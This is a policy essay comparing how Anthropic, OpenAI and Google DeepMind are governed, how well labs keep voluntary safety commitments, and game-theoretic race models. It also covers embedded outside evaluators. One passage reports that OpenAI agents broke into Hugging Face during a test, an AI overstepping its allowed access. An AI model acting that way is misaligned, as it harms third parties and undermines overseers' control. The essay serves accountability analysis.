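OpenAI's original structure gave its overseers more power than Anthropic's trustees have. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, and most had no shares in the company. OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in and advised them to view the investment in the spirit of a donation.

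On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board gave no details, and many staff and investors first heard of the decision from the public announcement.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to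 investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed these events for the new board. OpenAI's March 2024 summary reported that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

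The dispute was not mainly about safety, so it is imperfect evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. But it is very good evidence that legal authority may not be enough for a board to overrule a company's leaders. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could outvote them. They still had to give way because the staff were ready to leave and another company was ready to employ them, which would have left the board with nobody to run the laboratory.

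The directors might have done better with a public explanation and a successor whom the staff respected. They had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Anthropic's requirement to brief its trustees addresses part of this problem, but it would not remove the threat of a walkout, which depends on employees' loyalties and financial interests. Anthropic employees who believe in the company's safety mission might side with the trust, but many also own shares whose value a long delay could reduce.

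### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that the non-profit would no longer control. Former employees and charities objected that the non-profit would give up the main thing it existed to protect. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. After discussions with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

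OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, plus the right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

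The two attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the deal. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than ordinary PBC law, which would let them weigh the two against each other. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance, so in this case two public officials do act as a forum.

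The conditions also preserved the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to add protections to a model and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he may observe. In a dispute like the one imagined at Anthropic, the committee could stop the release without first winning a vote among the company's directors.

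OpenAI's overseers are less separate from the company than the chart suggests. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, so it has more to give to charitable work when OpenAI does well commercially. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. OpenAI may fix problems before the committee has to act, or the committee may be reluctant to act.

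### DeepMind inside Google

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It is a unit of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation that is not required to balance a public benefit against profit. Demis Hassabis, who leads the unit, answers to Google's chief executive, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them.

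DeepMind's founders tried for years to set up a different arrangement. In 2014 they negotiated an agreement that, according to a 2019 account in The Economist's magazine 1843, would have given an ethics board control over any human-level AI DeepMind built. They later proposed making DeepMind a separate legal entity with a charity-like structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology.

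Google ended the talks over DeepMind's independence in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that an internal group made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and made the combined unit responsible for its flagship models. Google became less likely to give DeepMind independence as the laboratory grew more commercially important.

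Google can still hold back a model. Before ChatGPT appeared, its executives declined to give the public open access to LaMDA, a chatbot it had already built, partly because they worried about false or offensive answers and damage to Google's reputation. But these executives also ran the business, and they changed course within months after a competitor's product became popular. If Google's leaders and DeepMind's researchers disagreed about a release today, the researchers could object, resign or speak publicly, but nobody outside the chain of command could stop the release.

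### The three structures compared

The OpenAI column describes the terms of October 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | A majority of the board; the trust elects four of seven directors | The company's board, which the foundation appoints and can replace | Google's management, under Alphabet's board |
| Who can block a release over management's objection? | A majority of the board; the trust must work through its directors | The foundation's safety committee, directly | Google's senior executives and Alphabet's board |
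| Are the overseers free of financial interest? | Trustees have no stake; founders have very large ones | The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, for charitable purposes | No |
| Has anyone used the power? | The trust has appointed directors, but is not known to have overruled the company's leaders | The old board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back; no known case of the committee halting a release | Executives held back LaMDA; no independent body exists to use such a power |

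Anthropic's trustees are the most financially independent of these overseers, while OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a product. An overseer with both would be stronger than either, and nothing in Delaware law prevents Anthropic from giving its trust a veto over releases. OpenAI's leaders had planned to end the non-profit's control and did not volunteer for their present arrangement. The two attorneys general could insist on conditions because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Anthropic has always been a business, so no official has had the same leverage over it.

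## Do developers keep the commitments they publish?

Outsiders can compare what a company like Anthropic or OpenAI promised with what it later did, even though they cannot attend its board meetings. The leading developers have written their own safety frameworks, and they made further commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Promises to governments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

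- have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find weaknesses (red-teaming);
- share information about dangers with governments and one another;
- protect model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

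The commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones and were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The White House did not create a body to monitor them or a penalty for ignoring them.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024, with a more international group of 16 companies taking part. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Emirati company G42 alongside the large American companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not mitigate the risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. This amounted to a promise to pause, which most of the companies had never written into their own policies.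 However, each company could decide for itself how much risk was too much.

The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. Only twelve developers had published one by early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had missed the deadline by about a year. A company that trains no frontier models might reply that it had nothing to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

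Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

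The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. (The study gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the scores above mean it cannot exceed 21.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Companies appeared to do best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 per cent, but many passed automatically because they make no audio or images.

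The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the combinations, but they would have agreed on about half just by guessing, because about half the final answers were yes. Much of the difficulty came from the wording of the promises. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

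### Grading the frameworks and the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the non-profit SaferAI, examines what the safety frameworks promise, not whether companies keep to them. It scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. The standard is severe, since aviation has had a century of accidents to learn from, but companies that warn of catastrophe have little reason to object to it.

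The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. They gave the following grades to four of the American developers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
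| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | F |

The "existential safety" grade covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company got more than a D+, although several name this danger as a reason they exist. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition, and Anthropic's stayed the same. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, which they called "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

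The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers are well known for doing the same. A more sympathetic panel might have given every company higher grades. It would probably have ranked them in much the same order, because the earlier study of the White House commitments, which used yes-or-no questions instead of expert opinion, also put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google near the top.

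### What a low score means

A company can score zero without having broken a promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories never promised to publish evidence of their compliance. A company with excellent but secret protection for its weights would score zero, as would a company with no protection. Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness about security could weaken it.

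Scoring companies from public documents rewards those that write a lot. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on such commitments, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the rest. Members may be more careful, or just better at documentation. The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' abilities, but companies do this anyway to attract customers.

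These studies are better at finding promises that nobody can check than at finding broken ones. Outsiders can show that a company broke a promise only if the promise included a date or a definite action, or if the company admits breaking it.

### Admitted and alleged lapses

Anthropic confessed in October 2024. After a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

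- it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline;
- it had replaced the test tasks named in the policy for measuring a model's autonomy, without first amending the policy;
- some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts;
- tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required.

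Anthropic said that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe, and that the three extra days had produced better tests. The delay was trivial, but the weak testing methods matter more, because a model that gets only one attempt at a task can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but outsiders could not repeat the tests.

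A company can also meet a requirement on time but do it badly. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, as promised, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which saw additional private material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR later updated its review and published both versions.

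At other companies, the best-known complaints concern late or missing documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish the model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April, and critics said the card lacked detail. Google said that the release had been experimental and that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse for the delay, because the label does not reduce the damage a flaw can do in a model that anyone can use.

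OpenAI released deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation. In April it released GPT-4.1 without any, saying that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This is a better defence than Google's, because the White House commitment covered models stronger than a company's existing best, and OpenAI already had models stronger than GPT-4.1.

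A more serious allegation is that OpenAI failed to deliver computing power it had promised. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had already disbanded the team by then. It had three more years to keep the promise, but it is hard to see how it would have done so without the team.

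The lapses were plainer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months but didn't publish it until August. It also released Grok 4 in July without a model card, which it published about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but nobody outside xAI could see the results until August.

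After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic gave the institute early access to a new Claude model that summer.

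### Rewriting a rule before it applies

Anthropic responded to its missed deadline partly by doubling the time allowed between evaluations. It did so openly and for a decent reason, but a company that changes each rule it finds hard to keep can comply with all its current rules without having kept its original commitments.

When a developer changes a commitment is often more revealing than what it changes. Anthropic removed its promise to define the tests for each next safety level less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it would have had to keep that promise. It narrowed its security standard eight days before the same release. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic did not break a rule in any of these cases, because it changed each rule before the rule would have applied.

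Compliance studies can miss revisions to a company's commitments if they compare its conduct only with the current text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the commitments' weakness to their design, in which companies define safety, judge whether they meet their own definition, and revise it unilaterally. A party to an ordinary contract cannot rewrite the terms alone.

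Some revisions are improvements, and a policy that nobody may revise would soon be out of date. Outsiders can reasonably ask how close the company was to having to follow the old rule, whether it could have done so, and whether it offered anything of similar value in return. The longer testing interval does fairly well on these questions, but the security change does worse because it came so late. A company could avoid much of the suspicion if its revisions took effect only after a fixed delay, say six months, so that it could not adjust a rule to suit a product it was about to launch.

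### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most ambitious promise any of these companies has published. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

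OpenAI has never announced that the trigger has been met, and the clause makes it easy to avoid doing so because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the companies race because their leaders fear one another, each believing that he is the one who can be trusted with the technology. A chief executive who thinks this way would be reluctant to certify that a competitor meets the conditions, especially Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership.

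The clause also requires the rival to be ahead. If OpenAI gave both Anthropic and itself a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, Anthropic's chance would exceed the suggested probability, but neither company would be clearly ahead, so OpenAI could keep competing. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, which is what it was meant to prevent. Dario Amodei has described the American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

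OpenAI's conditional commitment to stop competing and help a rival would also be far harder to keep now than in 2018, when OpenAI was a small non-profit without shareholders. If it stopped competing today, it would have to abandon its plans for future models and explain this to investors and employees whose shares depend on those plans. The rival would also have to agree, and competition authorities might object to two leading companies combining their work.

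The OpenAI Charter's clause on helping a rival came closest to being tested in November 2023. During the five days Sam Altman was out as CEO, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined. The board was trying to resolve a leadership crisis, not responding to a rival's lead, and it did not say it was invoking the Charter. The clause could still work if one careful company were years ahead and OpenAI had little left to lose by helping. Otherwise, it is better evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared than of what the company will do.

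### Reviews and reports from staff

A company's own documents seldom show that it has broken a rule, so someone with access has to check. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its main procedures. Such a review concerned procedure rather than the quality of the company's judgements, so it could establish that a test was three days late but not that the test was any good.

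Staff can also judge quality, if they dare to speak up. In March 2026 Anthropic published its internal policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and protecting those who report them. A revision the month before had added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is useful because an employee who notices a skipped test may not know whether the rules allowed it.

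Both Anthropic and OpenAI once had contracts that discouraged departing staff from criticising them. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had threatened to cancel former employees' shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. The company then released them from those terms. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar restrictions, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

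### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, long before any final check would have happened.

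Anthropic chose Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had also given METR access, was working with SecureBio, and was talking to Hugging Face.

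EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people from METR company equipment, desks and much the same access as its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. METR may then disclose that something was removed and whether its conclusions depended on it.

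These terms are considerably better than the old ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of another part of the August Risk Report, was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not, and it removed nothing.

#### What METR found, and what readers could see

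METR's first large study under close access looked at how AI affects the speed of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

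They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

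Readers could not check most of this for themselves. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Speeding up other developers is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell which concern led to a given removal.

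The access still revealed a difference that no one scoring the public report could have noticed. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version. There it called a factor above two "plausible", although it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely to be too high than too low, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

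#### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic directly pays its evaluator, Accenture, which already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a common fund or from governments, but neither source is available yet. Accenture has a billion-dollar plan and a commercial partnership with Anthropic to protect, which give it good reasons to keep Anthropic happy.

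METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, apart from free use of its models, but it acknowledges strong social ties. A month before Anthropic announced METR's team, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if the law required it to be as independent as a financial auditor. Auditors cannot, for example, audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has also acknowledged pressure to stay on good terms with companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, records that METR let companies withdraw quietly, seldom contested their redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central.

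Those admissions support part of Gyges's case, but METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold for automated research, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority. METR can publish an unwelcome finding but cannot delay a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic has given a forum the power to ask questions but not to impose consequences other than embarrassment.

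Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that checking promises should be the main task yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can judge the evaluators too. The study of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, which made it a disappointing start by that standard.

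#### Have rivals followed?

Altman agreed to the same first step for OpenAI in September, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). In the same period, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That pledge is looser, because an auditor may visit for a week and see only what the company selects. OpenAI had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in and publish a detailed account of its methods. But an investigation of one incident is temporary, and there is no public record of a permanent team at OpenAI or Google DeepMind on terms like METR's at Anthropic.

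There are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies and harder for a company to pick a lenient evaluator. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay for them and how to secure their access and independence.

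## Can building a dangerous technology be the responsible choice?

An embedded evaluator can judge how carefully Anthropic builds AI, but has no say in whether Anthropic should be building it. The company's founders thought AI might cause a catastrophe and started a company to build it anyway. Many people who share their fears think this was a mistake, and the disagreement depends on a few premises.

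### The founding argument

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company decides.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk, by building well and by changing what other developers do.
4. Therefore careful people should build it.

Dario Amodei set out much the same reasoning, though without numbered premises, in the November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's delays. He is most emphatic about the second premise, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Whether a model helps someone make a weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how its developers train it, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

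He supports the third premise with what he calls the race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt, attracts staff whom rivals also want, and gives the public detailed analyses of risk. He argues that these activities can make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company.

He argues least for the first premise, that AI is coming regardless. He calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be made safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But the benefits are a reason to want AI, not evidence that it is coming regardless. The premise also doesn't distinguish whether somebody will build AI from when. A technology can be inevitable and still arrive ten years later than it might have, and researchers could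 spend those years making it safer.

### An invented calculation

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent without the careful firm. If the firm joins the race, it leads 40 per cent of the time, and its AI then carries a 5 per cent risk. The rest of the time a rival leads, with a risk of r per cent. The total risk is

R = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × r

The result depends on what the firm's presence does to its rivals.

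| Firm's own risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9%, because they follow its example | 7.4% |
| 5% | 12%, because they hurry to keep up | 9.2% |
| 5% | 13.3% | 10%, the same as without the firm |
| 8%, because it hurries too | 12% | 10.4% |

If the rivals' risk rises above about 13.3 per cent, the firm makes the world more dangerous, even though it is less than half as dangerous as any rival. The pressure that makes rivals hurry also acts on the firm. If that pressure raises the firm's own risk to 8 per cent, the threshold falls to 11.3 per cent.

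How often the firm leads also matters. If it led only 10 per cent of the time, at its original 5 per cent risk, a rise in the rivals' risk from 10 to 10.6 per cent would cancel all the good it did. A careful firm therefore has a strong reason to get ahead. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In the calculation, whatever makes the firm lead more often probably also raises r.

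The numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. People can also disagree about how much care achieves. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but its approach can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In the second case, the firm's own risk might be 9 per cent instead of 5, and the firm would do harm once its rivals' risk passed 10.7 per cent.

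### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical treatment, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than any of these companies' safety policies. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

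Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the team's enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it has now made those wins more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

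s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they dislike them more, and when skill counts for less compared with cutting corners (a low μ).

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone knows everyone's, the most capable team takes just enough precautions to win without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. Its safety is then Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. Setting μ = 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

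| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Surprisingly, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, not even their own. A team has no special reason to gamble if it can't tell that it is behind, or to hurry if it is ahead but can't tell that a rival is close. When enmity and μ are both low, though, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

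Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The founding of Anthropic looks bad on this model. It added another team, and the founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership, which suggests that enmity between the teams was not low. The case where every team knows the others' capabilities is also the closest to 2026, when customers and testers can measure a new AI system within days of its release. In the model, leads as narrow as those among the American companies leave very little room for safety.

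However, the model leaves out the third premise. All its teams have the same values, and none copies another's precautions. A team that was careful by conviction would just win less often. So the model shows how competition alone affects safety, while Amodei claims that competition is not the only influence.

#### Later models and an experiment

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten everyone into stopping. If disaster falls on all players alike, whoever causes it, each player counts the same loss whether they wait or go ahead, so the size of the loss makes no difference to their decision.

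This holds only if the danger is the same whichever developer wins, which Amodei denies. But his denial is not very reassuring, because if each developer thinks it is the safest, each has one more reason to build the technology first.

An experiment with human players complicates the case for a race to the top. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, which supports the idea that example matters, whether good or bad. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A careful company that takes the lead therefore sets a good example but also puts its competitors in the position where participants acted less safely. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a board of directors would act, but the pattern is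 plausible.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more favorable to the idea of responsibility and suggests that sincere concern has some value even between competitors. In its model, two firms continuously choose a speed between a pause and full speed, and they risk disaster whenever AI's abilities exceed what is known to be safe. If the firms care at all about losses to society beyond their own lost profits, slowing down together becomes easier to sustain.

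### Has the race to the top worked?

The usual evidence is that eleven other companies have published safety frameworks since Anthropic did. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the others had all done the same within a few months.

The dates only partly fit that account. OpenAI published a draft after three months, and Google DeepMind published a framework after eight. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months and says that if the companies were racing, they were not moving very fast.

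Imitation is also only one possible reason that other developers published frameworks. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had promised governments a framework by February 2025, and Meta published its framework and xAI a draft that month. METR had also been promoting the idea to developers since 2023, so some companies may have listened to METR instead of copying Anthropic. OpenAI's draft is the most likely case of imitation because it came soon after Anthropic's policy and before any government deadline, but METR could have prompted it too.

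Anthropic may still deserve credit for a different reason. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A government can more easily require something that a company has already shown to be possible. In that case, the careful company contributed to safety by designing practices that the state then required, rather than by getting its rivals to compete to be good.

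#### Recruits and customers

Amodei also describes how hiring puts pressure on other companies. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

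This is believable, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers and can hardly ignore why they lose them. But Amodei names no practice or company, so nobody else can check the story. The effect should also be strongest for practices that candidates can see from outside. They can read a published policy, but they have little idea how well an employer protects its model weights, which was the weakest area when Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments.

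Customers press for reliability, but they will not notice if a developer does a poor job of testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Somebody has to set a minimum standard that applies even to the least willing company.

#### Copying the exceptions

Companies can also copy each other's leniency. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless six months before OpenAI's framework included one, and Google DeepMind's framework has a similar clause. The evidence of imitation is no stronger for the frameworks than for these clauses, so anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading the frameworks should at least consider whether it helped to spread the clauses too.

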